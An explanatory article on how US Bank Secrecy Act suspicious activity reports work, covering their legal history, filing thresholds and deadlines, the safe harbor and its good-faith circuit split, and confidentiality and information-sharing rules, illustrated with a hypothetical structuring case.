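# How Bank Secrecy Act suspicious activity reports work: thresholds, safe harbor and confidentiality

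## What a suspicious activity report is and how the duty to file arose

A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report in which a bank or other financial business tells the United States Treasury that a transaction may involve crime. The duty to file comes from the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), a 1970 law that Congress has often amended. The Act limits bank secrecy by requiring financial businesses to keep records of their customers' dealings and report some of those dealings to the government. SARs go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that writes the detailed rules and stores the reports. Investigators use a SAR as a lead. It is not an accusation, and the bank does not have to prove that anyone broke the law.

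### One report, from teller to police

In a hypothetical case, a man who runs a small landscaping firm brings $12,000 in cash to a bank. The teller mentions that the bank has to report cash deposits above $10,000. He takes $3,000 back and deposits the rest. Over the next two weeks he makes four more cash deposits at three branches, each a little over $9,000. The teller tells the bank's compliance department about the first visit, and the department's software flags the later deposits.

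FinCEN's *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations; Requirement To Report Suspicious Transactions* (1996), the rule that introduced the SAR, lists both things he did as warning signs: making repeated cash payments that each stay under the reporting threshold, and changing a transaction on learning that the bank must report it. An analyst reviews the account, finds no evident source for so much cash in a firm of that size, and concludes that the man is probably splitting his deposits to avoid a report, which is a crime called structuring. This suspicion triggers the bank's duty to file, ordinarily within 30 days of detecting the facts. The bank sends a single form to FinCEN alone and keeps the deposit records itself.

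Nobody at the bank may tell the landscaper about the suspicious activity report (SAR). If he finds out and sues, a statutory safe harbor protects the bank and its staff from liability for reporting him. Some months later, a tax investigator searches FinCEN's database for the landscaper's name, finds the SAR and asks the bank for the records behind it. The landscaper may be laundering drug money or only hiding income, but the bank was not required to determine which.

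The reporting system has five parts: a trigger for filing, a deadline, protection from lawsuits, secrecy and a single recipient for the reports. Congress and the Treasury created them in stages between 1970 and 1996.

The landscaper was trying to avoid a different report, the currency transaction report (CTR). A bank files a CTR whenever a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day, whether or not anything looks wrong. Filing a SAR requires judgment, and the report can concern a wire transfer or a loan as well as cash. The teller was free to mention the CTR, but she would have broken federal law by mentioning a SAR.

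### The 1970 Act and the Supreme Court

The original Act provided for the cash report but imposed no duty to report suspicions. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's later account, Congress was mainly worried that some larger banks had stopped photocopying the checks that passed through them, which deprived investigators of evidence, and that Americans were using banks in countries with strict secrecy laws to evade taxes and other domestic law. Congress therefore gave the Treasury power to require records and reports with "a high degree of usefulness" in investigations. The Act's penalties applied only to violations of Treasury regulations, so it had no effect until the Treasury issued them. Those regulations required banks to identify their account holders, copy most checks above $100 and report cash transactions above $10,000. The $10,000 threshold has been in place for half a century,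 though *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS, reported in September 2026 that the Treasury was considering higher reporting thresholds.

In June 1972 a California bank, several bank customers, the state's bankers' association and the American Civil Liberties Union sued, arguing mainly that the Act violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and seizures. A three-judge court upheld the record-keeping requirements but struck down the domestic cash reports, because the statute was broad enough to let the Treasury demand details of almost every transaction, including personal checks. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that part of the decision, six votes to three. The majority considered only the regulations the Treasury had actually issued. Those regulations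 required reports only of abnormally large cash transactions, to which the bank was itself a party, and the majority found this reasonable. The records stayed with the bank until the government obtained them by ordinary legal process, such as a subpoena.

The Court did not decide whether a domestic report violates the rights of the customer it describes. None of the customers who sued had claimed to have made a cash transaction above $10,000, so the Court held that they had no standing to challenge the domestic reports.

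Two years later the U.S. Supreme Court answered most of the question in *United States v. Miller* (1976). After a fire in January 1973 at a Georgia warehouse rented by Mitch Miller, firemen and sheriff's officers found a 7,500-gallon distillery and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey there. Federal agents subpoenaed his two banks, which showed them his account records without telling him. Miller argued that the government had sidestepped the Fourth Amendment by first forcing banks to copy their customers' checks and then collecting the copies. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that he had no Fourth Amendment interest in the records because they were the banks' own business papers and held only information he had voluntarily given to the banks. It said a depositor "takes the risk, in revealing his affairs to another," that the other will pass the information to the government. The majority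 also found that the banks' silence toward Miller, "however unattractive it may be," was not a legal fault.

SARs did not yet exist when either case was decided. *Miller*'s reasoning extends to them fairly easily, since a bank that files a SAR is passing on what its customer revealed to it, but the facts of both cases differ from a SAR filing. The cash reports in *Shultz* depended on a fixed sum, and the agents in *Miller* had subpoenas for one man's accounts. A bank files a SAR without a subpoena, describing a customer's dealings to the government because the bank itself finds them suspicious. Justice Lewis Powell, who wrote the *Miller* opinion, had expressed concern in a separate *Shultz* opinion about wide-ranging inquiries into "intimate areas of an individual's personal affairs." In *Miller* he could set that concern aside because the subpoenas were narrow.

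Congress passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act in 1978. EPIC's *Right to Financial Privacy Act*, a summary by a privacy advocacy group, describes the law as essentially a reaction to *Miller*. The law generally requires a federal agency to notify a customer and allow time to object before it obtains the customer's bank records. Congress later prohibited notifying customers about SARs.

### Criminal referral forms

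Banks reported suspected crimes well before the SAR existed, under rules their regulators had issued separately from the BSA. From the early 1980s, a bank that knew of or suspected a federal crime filled in a criminal referral form. According to the Treasury's proposal for the SAR system in the Federal Register (1995), the bank sent copies to its main federal regulator and to federal law enforcement, in most cases the Federal Bureau of Investigation, the Secret Service and the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service.

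Each regulator had its own version of the form, and no agency kept a central file. Investigators in different regions received different forms from different banks and had trouble telling which ones concerned the same people. The volume, which FinCEN (1995) put at more than 150,000 forms a year from over 10,000 banks, made this worse. *Money Laundering* (GAO, 1995), which Congress's audit office published that May, found that the reports had led to investigations but that, with nobody in overall control of them, the government had no way to ensure that it made full use of the information.

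Banks had no proper channel for reporting suspicions that fell short of a suspected crime. The CTR form had a box marked "suspicious," and some banks used it even for transactions that involved no cash. Others telephoned the local office of a federal agency. According to the Federal Register notice, banks that were unsure what to do filed every form that might apply.

### The laws of 1992 and 1994 and the single form of 1996

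The regulators began work on a common form and a shared database in 1991. Congress provided the legal basis with the Annunzio-Wylie Anti-Money Laundering Act of October 28, 1992. Section 1517 of the Act added subsection (g) to section 5318 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, and three of the regime's five parts are based on that subsection.

The first paragraph let the Treasury require any financial institution, and its directors, officers, employees and agents, to report "any suspicious transaction relevant to a possible violation of law or regulation." The second barred an institution that reports a transaction from notifying anyone involved in it. The third created the safe harbor, which protects the institution and its staff from liability to anyone, under federal or state law, for making the report or for failing to tell the customer about it. Without the protection for failing to tell the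 customer, a customer could have sued the bank for complying with the second paragraph.

The same Act, the *Annunzio-Wylie Anti-Money Laundering Act*, also let the government revoke the charter or end the deposit insurance of a bank convicted of money laundering, and fine institutions even for negligent breaches of the reporting laws, according to a summary of the Act.

Even so, the 1992 text provided only that the Treasury "may" require reports, and it did not specify who should receive them. The Money Laundering Suppression Act of 1994 required the Treasury to designate, as far as practicable, "a single officer or agency" to receive the reports, and it made that officer or agency responsible for referring them to the appropriate police or supervisors.

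In the 1995 Federal Register notice, the Treasury called its traditional reliance on cash reports neither adequate nor cost-effective. Banks had become much better at spotting large amounts of cash, and getting cash into a bank is at most the first stage of laundering it. The later stages use transfers and investments that cash reports don't capture. The case for suspicion-based reporting was that launderers have to go to financial institutions, and the people who work there are more likely than government officials to notice when a transaction makes no commercial sense.

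FinCEN published the final rule on February 5, 1996, and it took effect on April 1. The five agencies that supervise banks, savings institutions and credit unions matched their own rules to it, so one SAR sent to FinCEN met every agency's requirements. Banks still had to keep supporting documents but no longer had to attach them. FinCEN said in a press release, *Simplified Reporting System Benefits Bankers and Law Enforcement*, that one system had replaced six and that more than a dozen federal agencies could see each report at once. Bankers expected their related paperwork to fall by 80 percent.

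The banks welcomed the single form but were divided over the definition of suspicion. FinCEN wanted them to report transactions that had no apparent business purpose, or that did not fit the customer, whenever the bank knew of no reasonable explanation. Several commenters objected to reporting people with no definite link to wrongdoing. FinCEN replied that money laundering, unlike most crimes, consists of steps that appear lawful, such as opening an account or wiring funds, so a rule limited to visible wrongdoing would miss it. It kept the provision but required banks to examine the available facts before deciding that there was no reasonable explanation. It also dropped a reference to what a "class of customer" would normally do, after commenters warned that banks would start comparing groups of people by their personal characteristics.

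FinCEN's answer describes laundering well, but it also means that some SARs will be about lawful customers who did something odd. Because filers may not tell customers about a SAR, those customers get no chance to explain what they did.

### Which businesses must file

The 1996 rule covered banks, savings institutions and credit unions. Launderers could still use other businesses, so FinCEN moved to extend the duty to those too. It proposed to add money transmitters and sellers of money orders and traveler's checks in FinCEN's *Proposed Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations* (1997), casinos and card clubs in a second *Proposed Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations* (1998), and currency exchangers in FinCEN's *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations* (2002). All of these businesses must now file SARs, as must securities brokers, mutual funds, insurance companies, futures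 brokers, non-bank mortgage lenders and the government-sponsored housing finance companies. Dealers in precious metals and operators of credit card systems must run anti-money laundering programs but don't have to file SARs. In July 2025 Congress extended the BSA to issuers of payment stablecoins, which are digital tokens pegged to a currency.

The Treasury had been able to require those programs since 1992. The main contribution of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in October 2001 after the September 11 attacks, was to make them mandatory, as FinCEN (2026) recounts in a proposal to reform the program rules. The Act also added requirements to verify customers' identities. A program needs internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent audits. In the landscaper's case, the bank's program is why the teller knew whom to tell and why software was monitoring the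 branches.

The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021, kept the SAR but changed the framework around it. Congress complained that the regime had not been comprehensively reformed since 1970 and was still designed for decades-old technology. The Act required the Treasury to publish national priorities, and examiners are to judge each institution's program against them. It also replaced the statement of purpose in the U.S. Code's *Money and Finance* title. The 1970 version covered only useful records and reports, while the new one adds preventing money laundering and terrorist financing through "risk-based programs" and sharing information between institutions and the government. The Act also requires the Attorney General to report every year on how often the data leads to a subpoena, an arrest or some other action.

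Investment advisers are the largest group whose duty to file has yet to take effect. A September 2024 rule would have required many of them to run anti-money laundering programs and file SARs from January 1, 2026. FinCEN's *Delaying the Effective Date of the Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism* (2026) moved the date to January 1, 2028, so that the bureau could review the rule and fit it to the industry's varied business models. FinCEN estimated that the delay would save about $1.45 billion. Transparency groups objected that sanctioned individuals and corrupt officials would exploit the gap for two more years, and that many advisers already had much of the required compliance system because they belonged to banks or brokerages. FinCEN conceded that the delay may prolong the financial system's exposure to risks the Treasury had already identified, but judged that the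 savings justified it.

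## When a report must be filed, and how the filer is protected from lawsuits

The analyst who reviewed the landscaper's deposits was applying FinCEN's rule for banks, section 1020.320 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The current text, in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, requires a bank to file a SAR when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the transaction is of a kind the rule describes.

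### What counts as suspicious

Banks rarely know that money comes from crime, so most SARs rest on suspicion. "Suspects" refers to what the bank's staff actually think. "Has reason to suspect" is an objective test that depends on what a reasonable bank would have concluded from the same facts, so a bank can't excuse a missing SAR by showing that nobody noticed clear warning signs in its own records.

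The rule covers money from crime, transactions meant to disguise such money, and transactions designed to evade the BSA itself, such as structuring. The broadest provision, which divided bankers in 1996, covers transactions that have no apparent lawful purpose or do not fit the customer, and that the bank cannot explain. Suppose a retired teacher suddenly receives $40,000 in her account and transfers it out the next day. The bank has to file unless its records explain the transfers, for example by showing that she has just sold one house and is buying another.

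Attempted transactions count too, so a customer who abandons a wire transfer when the teller asks for identification may still be the subject of a SAR. The $5,000 can come from one payment or several related ones. The cash report covers a single day, but the SAR rule sets no period for adding transactions together, so ten suspicious transfers of $600 over two months can meet the threshold if they belong to one pattern.

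A bank may also report a smaller transaction voluntarily. It does not have to file a SAR for a robbery or burglary that it has reported to the police.

### The thresholds

The agencies that supervise banks have their own SAR rules, which also cover ordinary crimes such as fraud and embezzlement. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) rule for national banks, eCFR's *Suspicious Activity Report*, applies when a bank detects a suspected federal crime and believes that it was the victim or was used to commit the crime. The threshold for filing depends on whom the bank suspects. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that bank examiners use, gives the same thresholds.

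Money services businesses, such as money transmitters and currency exchangers, have a lower threshold under eCFR's *Reports by money services businesses of suspicious transactions*.

| Filer and activity | Minimum sum |
|---|---|
| Bank: suspected laundering, evasion of the BSA, or no apparent lawful purpose | $5,000 |
| Bank: suspected crime involving one of its own staff or another insider | None |
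| Bank: other suspected crime, with an identifiable suspect | $5,000 |
| Bank: other suspected crime, with no identifiable suspect | $25,000 |
| Money services business: most cases | $2,000 |
| Issuer of money orders or traveler's checks, reviewing records of those already sold or processed | $5,000 |

A bank that sees $6,000 of apparently laundered money must file even if it cannot identify a suspect, because the $25,000 threshold does not apply to suspected laundering.

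The rule for money services businesses omits the test of what a particular customer would normally do, which would be hard to apply to someone who comes in once to send money abroad. It adds a provision on using the business to facilitate crime. When several such businesses handle the same transaction, one complete SAR is enough for all of them.

### The deadline in a worked case

A bank has 30 calendar days to file, counted from the day it first detects facts that may be a basis for a SAR, not from the date of the transaction. In their guidance, regulators have long treated the period as starting when a review gives the bank reason to suspect something, rather than when software first flags an account. Because a slow review postpones the deadline, they also tell banks to review alerts promptly.

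Suppose the landscaper deposited the first $9,000 on Monday, March 2, 2026, then $9,200 on March 5, $9,400 on March 9, $9,100 on March 12 and $9,300 on March 16. The total is $46,000, but no single day exceeded $10,000, so the bank filed no currency transaction report. On March 23 the analyst concludes that he is probably structuring, so the SAR is due by April 22.

If the bank had no suspect on the day of detection, it could take another 30 days to identify one, but it would have to file within 60 days of detection. The landscaper's name is on the account, so the extension is not available here. Money services businesses never get the extension. If a violation needs immediate attention, such as a laundering scheme still in progress, the bank must telephone a law enforcement agency at once and still file the SAR on time. A national bank must also call the OCC.

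The bank must keep a copy of the SAR and the supporting records for five years. A national bank's management must promptly notify the board of directors, or a committee the board has chosen, of the filing. If the suspect is a director, management notifies the other directors but not the suspect.

### The October 2025 guidance

Many banks had become unsure how much of this work the law requires. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking agencies answered four questions about it in FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). FinCEN said when it announced the answers that it wanted to stop institutions from spending resources on work that does not give investigators the information they need.

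According to the first answer, a bank does not have to file a SAR just because transactions are close to $10,000. It must also have some reason to think that the customer is trying to avoid the cash report. A restaurant that deposits about $9,500 every Monday because it takes in that much over the weekend is not structuring. The landscaper's deposits are suspicious because he cut the first one when he heard about the report. Structuring depends on the customer's purpose, so it can involve deposits of any amount, at one bank or several. Banks may still use software that flags sums just under the threshold, as long as they tailor it to their own risks.

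The agencies said that a bank does not have to separately review a customer after every SAR it files. It can rely on its ordinary monitoring if that monitoring is reasonably designed to catch suspicious activity. In October 2000 FinCEN had suggested that institutions report continuing activity at least every 90 days, and according to the agencies, people came to treat this suggestion as a duty to conduct a separate review.

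A bank may still use the 90-day cycle. Suppose the landscaper's bank detects the suspicious activity on March 23 and files its first SAR on April 22 (day 30). He then makes six more deposits of $9,300 by mid-July. The 90-day period runs from April 23 to July 21 (day 120), and the bank files a second SAR, covering those 90 days and the additional $55,800, by August 20 (day 150). If a bank has no suspect and files its first SAR on day 60, the period ends on day 150 and the second SAR is due by day 180. A bank that does not use this schedule must still report new suspicious activity within the normal deadlines.

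Under the last answer, a bank need not document a decision not to file. If it chooses to, a short statement is usually enough, though a complicated case may deserve more. FinCEN and the other agencies stated that none of the answers changes the law, so a cautious bank may keep writing such notes in case it has to explain to an examiner why it did not report a customer who turned out to be a criminal.

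### The effort to raise the thresholds

Bankers and many Republicans in Congress want fewer transactions to require reports. Their bills would raise the $5,000 threshold to $10,000 and the $2,000 threshold to $3,000, and triple the threshold for cash reports to $30,000. The agencies would then adjust the figures for inflation every five years. The $25,000 threshold for crimes without a suspect would not change.

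The House bill is H.R. 1799, the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Representative Barry Loudermilk introduced it in March 2025, and the Financial Services Committee sent it to the full House, with amendments, on March 19, 2026. All but one of its sponsors are Republicans. The Senate counterpart is S. 3017, the STREAMLINE Act, which nine Republican senators introduced in October 2025 (Office of Sen. John Kennedy, *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape*, 2025). Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

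Loudermilk also tried to attach the change to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In June 2026 he and Darren Soto, a Democrat, filed it as one of more than 1,300 proposed amendments, according to *Supporting CTR/SAR modernizations, MBL relief in House NDAA* by America's Credit Unions, a trade group that had backed the same idea for the previous year's bill. The amendment does not appear in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of some 300 amendments for the House floor, and the House passed its defense bill in July without adopting it. In its update *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the trade association ASA expected the two chambers to vote on a compromise text only after the November elections, so negotiators could still add the thresholds.

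The Treasury can change the SAR thresholds without Congress because they are set by regulation. On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that the department was considering raising the thresholds, then $5,000 and $2,000, and having them take account of how long a bank has known a customer. PYMNTS reported that the aim was to reduce the burden on community banks. A long relationship helps a bank judge what is normal for a customer, but long-standing customers can also hide income or launder money, and may find it easier to do so if the bank is less ready to report them.

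Supporters of the increases argue mainly from inflation and cost. Kennedy's office pointed to more than 50 years without an update, but that is true only of the cash report threshold. The $5,000 SAR threshold dates from 1996, and consumer prices have roughly doubled since, so raising it to $10,000 would come close to restoring its original value. The $2,000 threshold took effect in 2002, and raising it to $3,000 would not fully make up for inflation since then. The cash threshold would have to rise to around $80,000 to match its value in the early 1970s. Jim Nussle, who heads America's Credit Unions, had a point when he called the proposed increases "conservative" in a letter quoted by CU Times (2025).

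In a June 2026 letter to FinCEN, published by the House Financial Services Committee (2026), Republican lawmakers complained of an emphasis on "low-value reporting." They put the annual cost of BSA compliance at $59 billion, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2026). That figure covers far more than SARs, so it is little help in estimating what a higher SAR threshold would save. Simpler forms might save time without losing any reports. Court (2026) recommended them, along with a review of the cash thresholds, in testimony to a House subcommittee in May.

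The case against higher thresholds is that small sums can matter a great deal. A terrorist attack may cost only a few thousand dollars, and people who defraud the elderly or traffic workers often move money in modest amounts. Unlike a cash report, a SAR is filed because someone has already judged the transaction suspicious, and a suspicion about $7,000 is not obviously less useful than one about $11,000. More broadly, Democrats at a September 2025 hearing accused the Trump administration of undermining the government's ability to enforce the law, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN director questioned by lawmakers on regulatory burden, BOI collection* (2025).

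How much information investigators would lose depends on how often banks continue to report smaller sums voluntarily. Banks could still report a suspicious $7,000 transaction, and the safe harbor would protect them.

### What the safe harbor covers

The safe harbor in section 5318(g)(3) protects the institution as well as any director, officer, employee or agent who makes a disclosure or requires someone else to make it. In the landscaper's case, that includes the teller, the analyst and the manager who approved the SAR.

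The protection covers both the SARs that the rules require and voluntary disclosures to a government agency of "any possible violation of law or regulation." A bank is therefore protected whether it reports $3,000 or $50,000 in suspicious activity. If the law protected only mandatory SARs, a bank would have to be sure that a transaction met the threshold and the legal definition before it could safely file. The protection also covers disclosures under "any other authority," such as a court order. FinCEN's bank rule makes clear that two institutions filing jointly have the same protection.

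The bar on liability "to any person" originally covered claims under federal and state law. In 2001, Congress extended it to claims under contracts, including arbitration agreements. So the landscaper cannot sue the bank for defamation over what it wrote in the SAR, for breaking a promise to keep his affairs private, or for keeping the SAR secret from him.

The clause protects the act of disclosing, but not everything a bank does to a customer it distrusts. If the bank also froze the landscaper's account in breach of its agreement with him, he could argue that his claim concerned the freeze and not the SAR. Under language from 2001, "person" does not include a government agency, and the clause gives no immunity from civil or criminal actions that a government brings to enforce its laws. Otherwise a bank that had helped launder money for years could escape punishment by filing a SAR about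 it. Regulators can still penalize a bank for filing late, and prosecutors can charge an employee who knowingly lies in a SAR.

### The dispute over good faith

The statute does not state whether a filer must actually believe that something is wrong, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether to require this.

The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, did so in *Lopez v. First Union National Bank* (1997). According to Lopez's complaint, First Union gave federal agents access to records of her electronic transfers on their spoken instructions alone. It later froze her account and disclosed more under a judge's seizure warrant. She sued under federal privacy laws and Florida law, and the trial judge dismissed the case because of the safe harbor. The appeals court agreed that the safe harbor protected the disclosures under the warrant, but it revived her claims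 about the earlier ones. It reasoned that to disclose a "possible violation," a bank must have a good-faith suspicion that a violation may have occurred, and nothing in the complaint showed that First Union suspected Lopez of anything. It also found that an agent's spoken request did not count as legal authority. The court added that a bank that suspects a violation in good faith is protected even if it is wrong.

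Two years later the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, reached the opposite conclusion in *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999). Lee was a former executive of the bank, which had investigated the handling of unclaimed customer funds. He sued for defamation over what he believed the bank had written about him in a SAR. The court held that the protection was unconditional, because the text does not mention good faith. It also noted that Congress had dropped an explicit good-faith requirement from an earlier version of the clause before passing the law.

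The First Circuit, which covers most of New England and Puerto Rico, sided with the Second in *Stoutt v. Banco Popular* (2003). Banco Popular suspected a customer, Stoutt, of check kiting, which means moving checks between accounts to draw on money that does not exist. It reported him to the Federal Bureau of Investigation on a criminal referral form, the forerunner of the SAR. Agents arrested him, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. Stoutt sued the bank for malicious prosecution, among other things. The court found no good-faith requirement in the statute and held that the bank's report described a possible crime on any reading. It also protected what the bank told investigators in follow-up conversations. A good-faith test would weaken the safe harbor, because a bank would often have to defend its motives in court before it was protected.

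*AER Advisors v. Fidelity* (2019) tested that reasoning on a much more serious allegation. An investment adviser and two of its clients, who had bought shares in a Chinese medical company, accused the brokerage Fidelity of knowingly filing a false SAR that blamed them for market manipulation to cover up its own conduct. They sued in Florida, where *Lopez* would have helped them, but the case was moved to a federal court in Massachusetts. The First Circuit held that its own reading of federal law applied, followed *Stoutt*, and concluded that even a deliberately false SAR could not support the suit.

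The statute's text favors the view of the First and Second Circuits. Congress removed a good-faith condition while drafting the clause and did not add one when it amended the clause in 2001, after *Lopez* and *Lee*. The bank in *Lopez* had also apparently reported no suspicion at all, so the facts differ considerably from those of an ordinary SAR. Still, the Eleventh Circuit's concern is serious. Under unconditional protection, a customer cannot recover damages over a report even when an employee invents an accusation out of spite, and must rely on the government to punish the lie.

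The split matters only if the bank had no genuine suspicion, because a customer whose bank made an honest mistake loses everywhere. Suppose a branch manager with a grudge against the landscaper made up the pattern of deposits. In New York or Boston, a judge would dismiss the landscaper's suit over the SAR even if everything he alleged were true. In Miami, he could try to show that the manager acted in bad faith, but without using the SAR, which the bank is not allowed to give him.

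## Who may know about a report: the secrecy rule, FinCEN's database and police access

The ban on giving the landscaper the SAR about him is part of a wider secrecy rule. The rule for banks, as published in the eCFR, bars a bank and its directors, officers, employees and agents from disclosing a SAR "or any information that would reveal the existence of a SAR." Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal officials are also barred from disclosing a SAR unless their official duties under the BSA require it.

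The ban was originally worded more narrowly. The 1992 law prohibited tipping off, which means telling a person involved in a transaction that the bank has reported it, and in 2001 Congress applied the same prohibition to officials. FinCEN's early rules copied that wording and did not expressly stop a bank from showing a SAR to someone uninvolved in the transaction. FinCEN's *Confidentiality of Suspicious Activity Reports* (2010), which took effect in January 2011, made SARs secret from everyone except the recipients it lists.

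FinCEN's *SAR Confidentiality Reminder for Internal and External Counsel of Financial Institutions* (2012) gives the reasons for the secrecy. A suspect who hears about a SAR may move the money or destroy evidence. Banks would be less willing to file if their reports might become public, and angry customers could threaten the people who wrote them. The danger of warning a suspect fades once a case is over, but the rule sets no end date for a SAR's secrecy.

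Anyone who unlawfully discloses a SAR risks up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. The 2012 advisory put the civil penalty at up to $100,000 for each violation, but inflation adjustments have since raised the maximum for a willful violation to $286,184, according to eCFR's *Penalty Adjustment Table*. That 2025 figure still applies because a government shutdown left a gap in the price data needed to adjust it for 2026, as Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains. A bank whose poor training or controls led to the disclosure can owe a further penalty for each day those problems continue.

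### What a bank may tell a customer

The confidentiality rule covers the SAR itself but not "the underlying facts, transactions, and documents upon which a SAR is based." The landscaper's deposit slips and account statements are underlying facts, since the bank would have them even if nobody had suspected him. A draft of the SAR or a memo on whether to file one is confidential because it exists only as a result of the reporting duty. Several courts had made this distinction before FinCEN wrote it into the 2010 rule.

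A document stating that a bank did not file a SAR is also confidential. FinCEN gave the example of a lawsuit in which someone demands a bank's files on companies A, B and C, and the files reflect its decisions on whether to report each company. If the bank filed a SAR only on company A, handing over the files on B and C while declining to discuss A would in effect reveal that SAR.

Banks have found the secrecy rule hard to apply when they suspect fraud. When regulators asked for ideas on reducing payment fraud in 2025, commenters asked how a bank could explain its actions on a customer's account without breaking the rule. FinCEN and the federal bank and credit union regulators (the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the NCUA and the OCC) responded on September 2, 2026 with their *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*.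 It lists things a bank can normally say to customers but does not change the law.

The landscaper's bank may ask him where the cash comes from. It may tell him that it is closing his account because his deposits look suspicious, and discuss their dates and amounts. If he deposits an altered check, it may tell him that it rejected the check because it suspected fraud. But it must not tell him whether it has filed a SAR. Morrison Foerster's *Banks May Discuss Suspicious Activity With Customers Without Compromising SAR Confidentiality*, a law firm's analysis, advises banks to train staff on this distinction.

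A customer who knows the law could easily work out from such a conversation that a SAR probably exists. The bank has still not broken the secrecy rule, because ordinary facts do not become secret when someone can infer a SAR from them. FinCEN made the same point in 2010 about a cash log that shows a clear pattern of structured deposits. An informed reader would guess that the bank had filed a SAR, but the log alone does not reveal one. If such inferences counted as disclosure, a bank would have to withhold ordinary records whenever they looked suspicious enough.

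This reading protects the bank better than the investigation, because a launderer who learns that his bank finds his deposits suspicious can empty the account the same day, even if a SAR never occurs to him. But it also lets a customer with an innocent explanation give it, which he could not do if the bank stayed silent. The agencies let banks decide case by case. As Morrison Foerster notes, the statement creates no safe harbor, so a cautious bank may still say very little.

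### When a litigant demands a SAR

By 2012 more and more private litigants were asking banks for SARs, and FinCEN worried that outside lawyers who did not know the secrecy rule would hand them over. If a private party subpoenas a SAR, the bank must refuse, cite the rule and the statute, and notify FinCEN of both the request and its response. A national bank must also notify the OCC.

Lawyers who withhold documents in a lawsuit normally list them and explain why, but listing a "suspicious activity report" would confirm that the bank had filed one. FinCEN's *Cross-Border Information Sharing by Financial Institutions and SAR Confidentiality* (2025) repeats earlier advice to use a generic label such as "nonpublic supervisory information" instead.

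A bank cannot waive the secrecy, even to defend itself. One commenter on the 2010 rule asked for a way to seek FinCEN's permission to show a SAR to a judge in private. FinCEN declined because the secrecy does not exist only for the bank's benefit and because the underlying facts would usually serve the bank just as well. The second reason is plausible in a dispute over a frozen account, but much less so when a customer alleges that the SAR was a lie. If the branch manager invented the landscaper's deposits, the account statements would show that the deposits never happened, but not that the manager had reported them.

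Prosecutors may disclose information from a SAR to a criminal defendant when the Constitution or a statute requires it, for example because the information helps to clear the defendant or casts doubt on a government witness. Officials may also provide SARs in response to a grand jury subpoena or a request from an appropriate congressional committee. They may not give them to journalists, private litigants or people who file freedom of information requests.

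### What institutions may share with one another

A launderer can use several banks, each of which sees only part of the pattern. The secrecy rule makes it harder for those banks to share what they have seen, so Congress and FinCEN have created several ways for them to do so.

A bank may share the SAR itself with some companies in its corporate group. Guidance from 2006 allows sharing with head offices and controlling companies, and FinCEN (2010) announced that certain institutions could also share SARs with most of their affiliates. Money services businesses and casinos wanted the same permission. FinCEN did not grant it because these businesses had no main federal regulator as banks do, and because most of the commenters who wanted wider sharing had not explained how they would prevent leaks.

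The September 2025 guidance encourages American institutions to share underlying facts with foreign institutions, including their own foreign affiliates and the foreign banks for which they process payments. They may share payment records, customers' stated occupations, device locations and alerts from their monitoring software. They must remove any analysis of whether the activity is suspicious, because that bears on the decision to file. The guidance interprets only the BSA, so privacy laws in either country may still prevent an exchange.

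Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects an American bank from lawsuits over what it voluntarily tells another institution, which neither the BSA nor the cross-border guidance does. According to the U.S. Code, institutions that notify the Treasury may share information about people, organizations and countries they suspect of possible money laundering or terrorist activity. If they follow the section and its regulations, they are not liable to anyone for sharing the information or for failing to tell the person concerned. This safe harbor is separate from the one for filing a SAR, and it does not permit banks to show each other their SARs, although two institutions can prepare a joint SAR.

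Suppose the landscaper also has an account at a second bank. If both banks have registered, the first may ask the second whether he deposits cash there too. The banks would learn far more from two sets of $9,000 deposits in the same week than from either set alone.

Many banks were unsure whether section 314(b) covered ordinary fraud. FinCEN said that it does in a fact sheet dated June 12, 2026, reported in ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN updates guidance for financial institutions on sharing information about fraud* (2026). FindKnowDo's *FinCEN Promotes Safe Harbor to Encourage Banks to Share Fraud Information* explains that fraud is one of the crimes whose proceeds people launder, so a bank that suspects fraud may also suspect laundering without first tracing any particular laundered money. Banks may exchange video footage, device identifiers and their decisions about accounts, including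 in real time. A bank that has never dealt with the person may receive the information and use it to decide whether to open an account for them.

This helps banks stop a fraudster who moves from one to the next, but a customer can also lose an account at one bank because of another bank's mistaken suspicion, without learning why. The law is also less certain than the fact sheet suggests. American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* points out that no court has tested whether section 314(b) covers fraud, and that some experts want Congress to settle the question. A court could reject FinCEN's reading after a bank had relied on it.

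More than 7,200 institutions had registered by fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They mentioned section 314(b) in over 65,480 SARs, about a third more than the year before but only a little over 1 percent of all SARs.

### From the filing to the police

FinCEN has required nearly all institutions to file electronically since 2012. The landscaper's bank submits its SAR online, and the SAR goes into a database with currency transaction reports and other BSA filings. Some state agencies have demanded their own copies. The bank must refuse unless the agency oversees its BSA compliance. An agency that is refused has to ask FinCEN for access.

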